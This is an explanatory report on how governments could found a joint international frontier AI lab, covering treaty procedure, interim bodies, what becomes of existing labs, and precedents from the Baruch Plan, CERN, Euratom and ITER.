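# Starting a joint international AI lab: phases, timelines and what happens to existing labs

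## What it takes to start a joint AI lab

A joint AI project is a programme in which several governments together sponsor and oversee the development of frontier AI, meaning models at or near the best current level. An organisation able to train such models is a frontier lab. The best-known frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies or parts of companies. In a joint project, governments would pool money, computers and scientists in a laboratory that answers to them.

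Plans for a joint lab differ over who would lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a US-led public-private partnership with allied countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also puts the United States at the centre, with a coalition of democracies around it. One joint laboratory, the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), is already past the proposal stage. The French presidency announced it on 2 December 2026 in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory backed by seven countries, with public computing time and €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1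 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027.

Many of the more ambitious plans aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Definitions vary, and Forethought's stricter one requires AGI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some forecasters expect one or both within a few years, and these forecasts are called short timelines. They pose a problem for anyone drafting a treaty, because a project that takes years to build may come too late to matter.

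### What the project needs

The largest requirement is compute, meaning the chips, power and data centres that train and run AI models. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. Proposals often include a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which some rule applies, such as a ban or a requirement to seek approval. Forethought proposes a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, a billion billion billion operations, which the project could change as algorithms become more efficient.

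Build-out means obtaining sites, power and chips and bringing data centres into operation. Governments can speed it up in ways that companies can't. Forethought suggests that governments promise to buy very large numbers of chips at a future date, which would make it less risky for chipmakers to expand. It also suggests that governments commission power plants or waive environmental rules.

Besides compute, a joint lab needs people who know how to run a large training job, and many of them already work for the frontier labs. A newcomer would also lack those labs' model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and their training methods, which are the code, data preparation and settings that produced the weights. A project that received only the weights could run a model but would struggle to build a better one, while one that received only the methods would have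 to pay for the training again.

The cost depends on how close to the frontier the project is meant to be. Forethought extends the trend in training compute and estimates that the largest single training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Such extrapolations could easily be wrong, and better algorithms could greatly reduce the cost. Still, even a hundredth of that sum, $10 billion, would be several times EFAI's starting funds.

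The last requirement is security, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. A project with many member governments has many people to watch, and it also has to guard against the members themselves. If engineers can make it work, Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each founding state a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of every founding state would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought says it is worried that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists.

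### From political decision to first training run

Starting a joint project takes roughly eight steps. The table lists them in their usual order, with the condition that holds each one back.

| Step | What happens | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Political decision | Leaders agree to set up the project and open talks | Nothing except the will to do it |
| Signature | Governments settle the text of a treaty and sign it | Agreement on the text |
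| Ratification | Each state completes its own approval procedure | Signature, then often a vote in parliament |
| Entry into force | The treaty becomes binding | The ratifications that the treaty requires |
| Site and power | Planners choose locations and secure electricity | A host country and some early money |
| Construction | Builders put up data centres and install chips | A site, power, chip orders and a body that can sign contracts |
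| Hiring | The project recruits researchers, engineers and security staff | A legal employer and a budget |
| First training run | The project trains its own model | Working compute, staff, methods and security, all at once |

A government ordinarily signs a treaty to show that it supports the text and intends to join, and the state later accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it. Negotiators can remove the second step by writing into the treaty that a signature alone binds a state. Article 12 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general rules for treaties, allows this. Many governments couldn't use this shortcut for a project costing billions, because they need their parliaments to approve the money.

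Between signing and ratifying a treaty, a state's only general duty is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The duty ends if the state makes clear that it doesn't intend to join. It might rule out sabotaging a joint lab, but it wouldn't oblige any state to pay for one.

A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the negotiators set the condition; if they set none, every negotiating state has to consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, needed 65 ratifications from any states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 particular states, so any one of them can block it indefinitely. The drafters of an AI treaty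 would have a reason to name particular states too, since a promise to stop rival projects is worth little without the countries that have them. But each country named could then keep the treaty from entering into force. Even an uncontroversial treaty can be slow. The Vienna Convention itself dates from May 1969 and didn't enter into force until January 1980.

The physical steps can begin before the legal ones are finished. Choosing a site, applying for power and ordering chips require a body that can sign contracts and a budget, and a host government or a company can provide both while parliaments are still debating. Hiring can happen during construction, and probably should, because the people who will train the models should have a say in the design of the data centres.

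The first training run has less room for delay, because one missing piece holds up all the others. But it can start before new buildings are ready if the project can rent or borrow machines. EFAI's access to public computing time helps explain how it can plan to open about six months after its launch, although opening a laboratory is a much smaller step than training a frontier model.

### Working before the treaty is in force

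International law has two established ways of starting early. One is provisional application, under which states carry out all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty says so or if the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, explains in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) that states can agree to it in a separate treaty or through a conference resolution. A state can also declare that it will apply a treaty provisionally, if the others accept. Syria did this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no clause on the subject, and no member state objected.

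Provisional application can be very fast. The European Union and the United Kingdom concluded their post-Brexit trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021, four months before it entered into force. The International Law Commission names urgency as one reason for using provisional application. It also concludes that, unless states agree otherwise, provisional application creates a binding obligation, which they must perform in good faith.

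The option to apply only parts of a treaty at first may be the most useful feature for a joint AI project. States could bring the clauses on budget, staff and sites into effect immediately and leave a disputed ban on outside training for later.

The main weakness of provisional application is that, unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can end it for itself by notifying the others that it doesn't intend to become a party. A withdrawal that would be a nuisance for a trade agreement could end a project with half its chips on the departing state's territory, so the drafters would want a long notice period and a rule about who keeps the hardware. The Commission is also explicit that provisional application is not a means of bypassing domestic procedures, so a finance ministry that needs a vote of parliament to spend money will still need one.

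The other device is a preparatory commission. The states that have signed a treaty set up this temporary organisation to get the permanent one ready, and a temporary staff, called the interim secretariat, does the daily work. Their signatures are enough to create the commission, which can open an office, rent buildings and train people.

The preparatory commission for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) timed its hiring around the convention's entry into force. According to its *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997), signatories created the commission on 13 January 1993, and it first met in The Hague less than four weeks later. The convention would enter into force 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification. The commission kept an authorised staff of 123 until that countdown began, then raised the number to 229. A further 148 trainee inspectors started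 their course in January 1997.

This was a sensible way to avoid paying inspectors who had nothing to inspect, but it made hiring depend on how quickly parliaments ratified the convention. The commission's plan allowed for the countdown to start as early as July 1994, but it did not start until the end of October 1996, and the convention entered into force the following April. By then the secretariat had filled only 175 of its 229 posts. The commission also took every decision by consensus among its 162 member states, and it handed a long list of unresolved issues to the permanent organisation. It had less trouble with buildings, largely because it borrowed them. The Netherlands lent it a headquarters free of charge and it leased a laboratory, while the permanent headquarters was not yet ready when the convention took effect. A joint AI lab could also start in a borrowed office, but it could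 hardly copy the hiring plan, because waiting for the last ratification before recruiting researchers would lose most of the time the lab was trying to save.

The nuclear test ban commission went much further because it had to build a worldwide monitoring system before the treaty entered into force. The treaty requires that system to be working on the day it takes effect. According to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*, the treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, the signatories set up the commission on 19 November, and its secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March 1997. The founding resolution gave the commission the standing of an international organisation, with the power to make agreements with host countries and to build and provisionally operate the network. Every state that signs the treaty becomes a member and owes annual dues.

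The treaty is still not in force after thirty years. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists nine of the 44 required states that have not ratified it: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Meanwhile, the temporary commission has 325 staff, an annual budget of $139 million and 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321.

For a joint AI lab, this precedent is about as worrying as it is encouraging. States can evidently build and run expensive technical equipment for decades under a treaty that has been signed but is not in force, although $139 million a year would cover little of the cost of frontier AI. But the treaty's prohibition is not yet binding, and while the commission can monitor for explosions, it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal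 to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. A joint AI project in the same position would have working data centres but no binding rule to stop others from racing it.

Some founders have let a joint project begin work under an interim arrangement, a working agreement that applies while members negotiate the permanent rules. The satellite organisation Intelsat began this way, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had a provisional council before its convention was in force. Forethought would make its whole proposed treaty an interim arrangement, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

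### Four fates for an existing lab

Frontier labs already exist, so the founders of a joint project have to decide what becomes of them. The same choice arises for national programmes. There are four possibilities:

- The lab continues beside the project. EFAI's founders want to rely less on American and Chinese providers, and those providers carry on as before.
- It works for the project under contract. Forethought would have the project hire one or more companies, and gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates.
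- The project absorbs it. Absorption is the transfer of a lab's staff, chips, models or ownership into the joint project, much as Google folded its Brain team and DeepMind into a single unit in 2023.
- It closes, at least as a frontier lab. A lab that won no contract under a ban on outside frontier training would have to stop that work, though it might go on selling older models.

A wind-down is a scheduled end to frontier development outside the project. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), proposals for an international project to manage the risks of advanced AI generally require all frontier development to happen inside it. Forethought's own plan is somewhat looser, because a member could still train above the threshold with the project's approval and with checks that the model doesn't become able to meaningfully automate AI research. The same plan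 can also give one lab a contract and wind down frontier development at its competitors.

How soon the project can start depends on what happens to the existing labs. A lab under contract can bring its data centres, staff and methods, so the project could be training models within months of a deal. Absorbing a lab provides the same assets if its owners agree to sell or a government can compel them to, and if the researchers don't resign. If the labs stay independent, the project has to assemble everything itself while bidding against them for chips and people. Closing the labs frees up those chips and people, but requires a rule that binds every country with a frontier lab. Closure has to wait until that rule enters into force, unless those countries pass it as domestic law or agree to apply it provisionally.

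## The Baruch Plan and the order in which rivals hand over their programmes

A rule that closes or absorbs frontier labs has to bind rivals as well as allies, and rivals will argue about who complies first. Governments had this argument in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy, including its own monopoly on the bomb, under an international authority. The offer failed, and the order of the steps was one of the main disputes.

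### What the United States offered

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control the new technology. Dean Acheson of the US State Department led a committee to prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired its five technical consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), published in late March, the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium supplies, bomb materials and the plants that make them. They rejected as unrealistic a ban on atomic weapons backed by inspectors.

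The consultants hadn't wanted to write about stages because they feared that a schedule would signal distrust of other nations, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972). Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the United States handed over everything in one step, the Soviets would be stronger. Acheson wanted the first stage to work as a test, so that the United States could stop if another country showed bad faith.

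The consultants put control of raw materials first and left most of the timing to negotiation. Acheson's committee, in a covering letter reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, gave the general order as raw materials, then industrial production, then explosives. The table sorts the consultants' list of American assets into that order.

| Stage | What passes to the Authority | What the United States still has |
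|---|---|---|
| Talks at the UN | Nothing physical; the other governments receive enough theory to understand the proposals | Everything else |
| The Authority opens, after ratification | Control of uranium and thorium, and all members' knowledge about them | Plants, bombs and weapons know-how |
| Industrial production | The Oak Ridge and Hanford plants, stocks of bomb material, and the knowledge to run them | Bombs and the Los Alamos laboratory |
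| Explosives | Los Alamos and weapons research; the bombs go too, on terms set by the treaty | No monopoly |

The consultants thought this was a fairly safe offer. They expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway, and guessed that sharing theory might speed up a rival's bomb by about a year, or perhaps not at all. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have atomic plants on its own soil.

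No document gave a date for surrendering the bombs. The covering letter, as Wu quotes it, required the United States to stop making them at some stage, but did not require this when the plan was proposed or when the Authority opened. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose as negotiator, presented the American proposal to the UN commission on 14 June. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that production would stop and existing bombs would be disposed of once a control system, with punishments for violators, was in effective operation. He also wanted to remove the great powers' veto over those punishments.

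### The Soviet reply

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. States would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and a committee would work out how to check compliance. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Wu notes that the Soviets recognised the first agreement couldn't guarantee a second one on control. They would accept periodic inspections of declared sites but refused permanent inspectors, and they offered almost nothing on hidden plants.

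The Soviets also worried, reasonably, that the United States would never destroy its bombs. They repeatedly asked for assurance and were told that it would do so once the safeguards protected everyone. The majority on the commission wanted the commission itself to decide when each stage was complete, which can't have reassured the Soviets, who kept losing votes there. Truman had privately told Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

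The commission sent its first report to the Security Council on 31 December 1946. Ten of the twelve members approved it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union. The talks continued, but in 1947 the delegates couldn't even agree on what "destruction" meant. The majority wanted to dismantle the bombs and put their nuclear fuel to peaceful use under international control, while a Soviet amendment called only for the weapons to be destroyed. The Americans replied that the fuel was the real danger. The General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

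A better schedule might not have saved the plan. Wu suspects that progress on the Soviet bomb hardened Moscow's position. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet records, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. So the episode is good evidence that rivals will fight over the order of transfer, but weaker evidence that the order alone can prevent a deal.

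### Why nobody wants to go first

Suppose state A has 10 units of compute and state B has 6, and both have promised all of it to a joint project. Neither can use the project's compute until both have finished handing theirs over. If the deal breaks down before then, each state is left with only the compute it has not yet handed over.

If A hands over its programme first, it has 0 while B still has 6, and if B goes first, it has 0 while A still has 10. Either way, the state that still has its programme gains a large lead and a reason to break its promise. The state due to go first can foresee this, so it may refuse to move even if both would prefer the finished project to a race.

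Suppose the finished project is worth 8 to A, continuing the race is worth 4, and being left exposed is worth −8. If *p* is the probability that B follows, A should go first only if 8*p* − 8(1 − *p*) > 4. This means A must be more than 75% confident that B will follow, which is a lot of confidence to have in a rival.

**Simultaneous steps** lower the threshold for *p*. If the states swap small amounts at the same time, A loses much less from a broken promise. Suppose failure is now worth 3 to A instead of −8. The same calculation then gives *p* > 20%.

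The states still have to agree on what counts as a fair swap. If they trade one unit for one, B runs out while A still has 4 units. If they trade in proportion, with A giving 1 unit each round and B giving 0.6, both reach zero after ten rounds. If B cheats in any of the first eight rounds, A is still ahead. If B cheats in the ninth or tenth, A falls behind by at most 0.6 units. B's worst case is that A cheats in the first round, which widens the gap from 4 units to 4.6.

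This remedy was hardly available in 1946, because the Soviet Union had no bombs to swap. It would have given up the freedom to build them in secret, which is hard to trade away in equal steps.

The American answer was **verification before transfer**. This protects A, which can see what B has before giving anything up. But B makes a concession by letting inspectors in, since they may show A where everything is while A is still fully armed. A fairer version would count both sides' holdings before either transfers anything. Even then, the inspectors would have to become more accurate as the transfers went on, because one unit hidden by B would hardly matter while A had 10 but would put B ahead once both sides had supposedly reached zero.

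**Reversible steps** would let a state take back its contribution if the other side cheated. The American plan was partly reversible, because plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition. But reversibility that reassures one state threatens the other, which would be joining a project that its rival could repossess. Forethought's kill switches and divided encryption keys are meant to solve this problem.

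Rivals can't take back knowledge once they have shared it. That suggests starting with things they can withdraw, such as borrowed computing time, and sharing training methods last. This order is the safest, but it is slow because a joint lab needs those methods for its first training run.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons from this history in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They found that radical plans for international control can win wide support when a technology seems to threaten human survival, although some of that support may be shallow or cynical. They also concluded that secrecy can do harm, that technical experts need political skill, and that governments mostly muddled through without a grand strategy.

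Wu's account fits the point about experts. The consultants who designed the plan declined to continue under Baruch, whose delegation came largely from banking. One of Baruch's deputies complained that scientists were too inflexible for politics. Wu also faults the United States for relying too much on a technical plan without paying enough attention to what the Soviets required.

The analogy with AI is weaker in several places, most worryingly in warning time. Baruch estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might need 12 months to produce a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. A state that seized a data centre with unencrypted model weights could start using the model almost immediately. Other members would have little time to respond, so a joint AI project would need its protections in place before it had anything worth stealing.

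AI models are also easy to copy, so a country could hand over a model's weights and secretly keep a duplicate, which it couldn't do with a bomb. Chips are more like uranium, because inspectors can count them and only one party can use them at a time. The quarrel over "destruction" is relevant to AI too, because deleting a model would achieve little if its owner still had the chips and methods to train another. A schedule of transfers would therefore do better to start with chips than with models.

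The American government owned the bomb and could have given it away with Congress's consent, but it doesn't own the frontier AI labs. An AI agreement is easier in one respect, because the United States and China both have frontier programmes and each would have something to trade.

### The United States and China in 2026

The two governments have started to talk about AI, but they have discussed little that resembles a transfer. The leaders agreed to launch an official dialogue in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman confirmed in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The first exchange took place in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

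President Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives the official Chinese list of results. One of the eight items establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

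US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for November in a speech quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

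Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The only statement on AI in the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is Xi's call for the countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent described a firmer result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on guardrails, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention one.

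None of these accounts mentions joint development, shared compute or common control of any lab. The leaders may have discussed these privately, but nothing public suggests they did. Warnings and testing methods are a sensible start for rivals, since neither side has to give up compute. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that even two days before the summit, public statements had not explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

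A deal to pool the American and Chinese programmes would probably run into trouble over chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the countries' improved relations. China could reasonably demand an end to those restrictions before it opened its labs to inspectors, to avoid locking in its disadvantage. The United States could just as reasonably want the inspections first. This would be much the same as the 1946 dispute over atomic bombs. A US-led coalition without China as a founder could avoid the dispute and start sooner, but Chinese labs would carry on outside it.

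## CERN, Euratom and ITER

The UN talks on atomic energy failed to control the bomb, but they helped start CERN. Physicists who attended as advisers saw each other every day, learned to work with diplomats and began to discuss privately how European countries might share equipment that none would pay for alone. By the time CERN's convention entered into force, the laboratory had 120 staff and a building site.

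CERN's founders had an easier task than Baruch, because no country had to give up a programme to join. A few years later the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) came closer to absorption when it took over a national research centre in Italy. The slowest of these projects is ITER, a fusion experiment in southern France that dates from a 1985 summit and isn't due to begin research until 2034.

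### CERN before its convention

*An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) dates the first public proposal to December 1949, when the physicist Louis de Broglie sent a message to a conference in Lausanne calling for an international laboratory with more money than any one country could provide. In June 1950 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, passed a resolution supporting regional laboratories. There wasn't enough money for a detailed study, so Italy, France and Belgium pledged about $10,000 to start planning.

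Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, then chose scientists as individuals and had them work out what to build before he formally appealed to governments. Such talks normally begin with governments appointing official representatives. In May 1951 the scientists suggested two particle accelerators, one second to none in the world and a smaller, more conventional one that would let experiments start early. They also suggested a provisional organisation to do the planning, which they expected to take 12 to 18 months and cost at most $250,000.

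At a UNESCO meeting in Paris in December 1951, government delegates resolved to set up a provisional council. The agreement creating it opened for signature in Geneva on 15 February 1952, and 11 governments signed. It entered into force 11 weeks later, on 2 May.

The *Agreement constituting a Council of Representatives of European States* (1952), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, needed only five states and $100,000 in pledges to enter into force. Three of the five, West Germany, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia, bound themselves by signature alone, and the other two, France and Sweden, ratified it. States that had signed but not yet ratified could take part in all the council's work. Most members promised cash, but Denmark offered the use of a physics institute in Copenhagen.

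The council could plan a laboratory, draft the permanent convention, carry out theoretical research and borrow members' equipment, but it had no explicit mandate to build anything. It had legal personality in the member countries, so it could sign contracts there, but its budget could not exceed the revenue it received. The agreement would lapse after 18 months unless members prolonged it, which they later did.

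The council first met from 5 to 8 May 1952, according to CERN's *Early beginnings*, and made the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi its secretary-general. Amaldi could hire staff, present the budget, and collect and distribute the members' money. He had less control over the technical work. Two groups designed the accelerators, a third planned the site and the organisation, and a fourth did theory under Niels Bohr. The senior officials lived in seven different countries and mostly worked part-time, which Kowarski, who ran the third group, admits was disruptive. Seifert also credits Amaldi with much of the success in winning over governments, but does so in an informal essay supporting a "CERN for AI" that Seifert describes as close to propaganda.

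The council itself took the larger decisions, including the choice of site. It invited offers in May 1952, compared four candidates using the same questionnaire and picked Geneva in October.

The member states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953. Ratification took another 15 months, during which the council went well beyond its planning role. It contracted an architect in July. The team designing the larger accelerator moved to Geneva in October and worked in university rooms and temporary huts. Another team prepared tenders for the smaller machine, so that CERN could place orders as soon as it had the legal power. Excavation began on 17 May 1954, four months before the convention took effect.

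Kowarski acknowledges that all this would have been a waste of money if ratification had failed. But the provisional organisation spent only about 3.7 million Swiss francs in total, just under 3% of the 130 million it estimated CERN would need over seven years. When the convention entered into force on 29 September 1954, the provisional council's property had no proper owner, and Amaldi was solely responsible for it for the eight days until the new council met.

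A joint AI lab could copy much of this. If the project cost $10 billion, 3% would be $300 million, enough to pay for staff, a design and some rented compute. But CERN spent its early money mainly on planning and preparation, and an AI lab that wanted to train a frontier model before ratification would have to commit a much larger share of its budget.

CERN's first accelerator, the Synchrocyclotron, started up in August 1957, and the larger Proton Synchrotron followed in November 1959. The Proton Synchrotron's designers were at first loosely instructed to explore building the biggest machine in the world. In 1952 they learned of strong focusing, a new way of arranging magnets that promised much higher energies, and changed their plans to use it. The idea came from Brookhaven, an American laboratory that soon began building a similar machine but finished it after CERN.

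So a joint laboratory did reach the frontier, ten years after the first proposal. It helped that the frontier moved slowly and that scientists at Brookhaven, the main competitor, supported the project and attended its design conference. A joint AI lab would compete with companies that release new models every few months and have good commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

Kowarski credits the early start to a precise and ambitious goal, the presence of scientists at every stage of planning, and a willingness to begin cheaply under a modest legal agreement. Kowarski was one of the people in charge and may be judging generously. The dates support the last point, since the provisional agreement entered into force in 11 weeks and the full convention took 65.

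### Why the national laboratories continued

Some experts wanted to build CERN around an existing national centre, with Copenhagen as the leading candidate. The founders chose a new site, partly to make clear that the laboratory belonged to all of them. But until they had their own machines, they relied on national institutions. Bohr's group stayed in Copenhagen during the first years, young experimenters trained at Liverpool and Uppsala, and the planners drew on British and French experience of running large atomic laboratories.

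None of those laboratories had to close or merge. CERN would do work that no European country had been willing to fund alone, so it took little away from the existing laboratories. The founders had avoided uranium fission because governments were secretive about it and wanted their own programmes. They chose high-energy physics instead, which was close enough to fission to benefit from the public enthusiasm for atomic research.

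Frontier AI is more like fission in this respect. It has obvious military and commercial value, and the countries that lead in it have much to lose by sharing it. The founders of an AI project could look for a neighbouring field too, such as safety research, but then they would not be starting a frontier lab.

### Euratom takes over Ispra

In March 1957, six western European states signed a treaty creating Euratom to help them build a nuclear power industry. The treaty required Euratom to set up a joint research centre.

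In April 1958, Jules Guéron, Euratom's head of research, compared building a new centre with taking over an existing one. *Nuclear Settlers in a European Land?* (Gerlini, 2024) describes his argument using Euratom's archives. He argued that building a new centre would use up time and scarce specialists, while taking over an existing one would avoid the slow first years and give the host country a larger centre than it could afford alone. As a safeguard, he wanted a rule that nobody could open a new national centre for at least five years after a transfer without Euratom's approval.

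Euratom's main difficulty was finding a country willing to hand over a good laboratory. Saclay, near Paris, was too large for Euratom's budget and too closely tied to the French weapons programme. Guéron hoped for Grenoble, but Charles de Gaulle, who disliked supranational bodies, returned to power in June 1958, and the head of the French atomic energy agency later broke off the talks. West Germany declined to give up Karlsruhe. That left Ispra, near Lake Maggiore, where Italy was still finishing its first nuclear research centre. Guéron described the choice as "faute de mieux" (for want of anything better).

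Most Italian newspaper articles opposed the handover. Ispra was the country's only nuclear research centre, it used 40% of the national nuclear budget, and the president had just inaugurated it. The government still signed the agreement on 22 July 1959.

Under the deal, Italy sold the centre to Euratom for 90 years, according to *Ispra-1 reactor*, a page by Sogin, the Italian company now responsible for dismantling the reactor. The time limit made the sale much like a long lease. Euratom was to invest about two-thirds as much as Italy contributed. Italy also promised 400 flats by May 1961 and 1,500 by the end of that year. It badly missed these targets, and the centre's managers had to book about 150 hotel rooms for incoming staff.

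The most valuable equipment was Ispra-1, a small American-designed research reactor that had been running since 1959. Sogin says Euratom took over its management in March 1963, while World Nuclear News' *Sogin takes on research reactor for decommissioning* puts the official transfer in March 1961. Many of the Italian staff left for other Italian centres and took the furniture with them, so the first Euratom employees had no chairs.

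Euratom sent its first group in July 1960, before it owned the site. In the interim, Italy appointed Euratom's choice of director, Gerhard Ritter, to manage the Italian staff as well. The two workforces shared the site with little friction, and Euratom absorbed the remaining Italian research groups in January 1962. By the end of 1961 the centre had 960 employees, well above the planned 800. Euratom had recruited them largely through personal contacts, and many had started without a formal contract, with only a piece of paper stating their monthly salary.

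The formal transfer took place on 1 March 1961, almost three years after Guéron's note, and serious research began in the middle of that year. Euratom needed about as long to take over the centre as Italy had needed to build it, since Italy ordered the reactor in October 1956 and had it running in 1959. Most of the delay came after the agreement was signed, while it went through the Italian parliament and the two sides prepared for the handover.

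Euratom then had trouble keeping its members interested. Its main project at Ispra was Orgel, a design that scientists hoped would become the European power reactor. But governments increasingly preferred to spend money on their own reactors and companies. When Euratom's five-year research programme ended in 1967, the governments couldn't agree on another, and the Ispra centre had to operate on one-year budgets. Orgel never became a commercial reactor. Ispra-1 shut down in 1973, and the centre moved quickly into non-nuclear research.

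Euratom is a discouraging precedent for absorbing existing labs. It took over one unfinished laboratory, while the stronger French and German centres stayed under national control and continued to compete with it for money and political support. It also gained smaller sites in other countries. The European Commission's *Nuclear decommissioning* lists Geel in Belgium, Karlsruhe in Germany and Petten in the Netherlands alongside Ispra. At Karlsruhe, Germany gave Euratom room for one specialised laboratory and kept the national centre. A joint AI project could easily end up with a second-tier lab that its owner was willing to sell, while the leading labs stayed outside.

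### ITER's two kinds of delay

ITER grew out of the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Cold War rivals Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for international cooperation on fusion. Joint design work started 29 months later, in April 1988. CERN had taken the same time to get from its first proposal to its provisional council.

The next stages were far slower. According to *ITER Key Historical Events* (Federici, Casci and colleagues, 2026), the partners approved a complete design in June 1998, but by then they doubted they could afford it, and the United States left that December. The others spent three years on a less ambitious version at roughly half the cost and approved it in July 2001.

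The ITER parties then had to choose a site, a question CERN had settled in five months. Canada, Japan, Spain and France all proposed locations. Europe chose its French site, Cadarache, over the Spanish one in November 2003, and Canada withdrew a month later. France and Japan remained deadlocked until June 2005, when Japan gave way in return for a deal on costs and a set of related research projects.

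China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER agreement on 21 November 2006. An interim council met that afternoon. Workers began clearing the site in January 2007, nine months before the agreement entered into force. According to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*, the seven partners expected at the time that ITER would be operating in 2016 and would cost €5 billion to build.

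The schedule now runs almost two decades later. ITER (2024) plans to start research in 2034, reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and begin using deuterium and tritium, the fuel intended for fusion power, in 2039. Compared with the 2016 schedule, full magnetic energy is three years later and the tritium stage is four years later. The nine-year gap between the first test previously planned for 2025 and the new start of research somewhat overstates the delay, because that test would have been brief and of little scientific value.

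Construction has recently gone better. Crews installed the seventh of the reactor's nine main sections in late November 2026, about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). They expect to install the last two by mid-2027. The estimated cost has reached €22 billion.

Some of ITER's delay comes from having several owners, and some would have happened to anyone building such a machine. The delay from the site contest was clearly due to having several owners. Nearly four years passed between the approval of the cheaper design and the choice of Cadarache, but the partners were also dividing up the costs and admitting new members in that time. The safest estimate of the delay caused by the contest alone is the 18 months of deadlock between France and Japan.

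Shared procurement is harder to measure. ITER's members contribute many of the parts themselves, which lets each give work to its own industry. ITER's annual report for 2021 describes these contributions as the key driver of progress in assembly. Six members supplied the superconductor for one set of magnets. For another magnet, Japan made the conductor and the United States wound it into coils. South Korea built four sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will surround the fuel, and Europe built five. The sections form a ring that workers cannot close until both suppliers have finished. Korea delivered its first section in August 2020, but the last European one arrived only in October 2026, as World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports.

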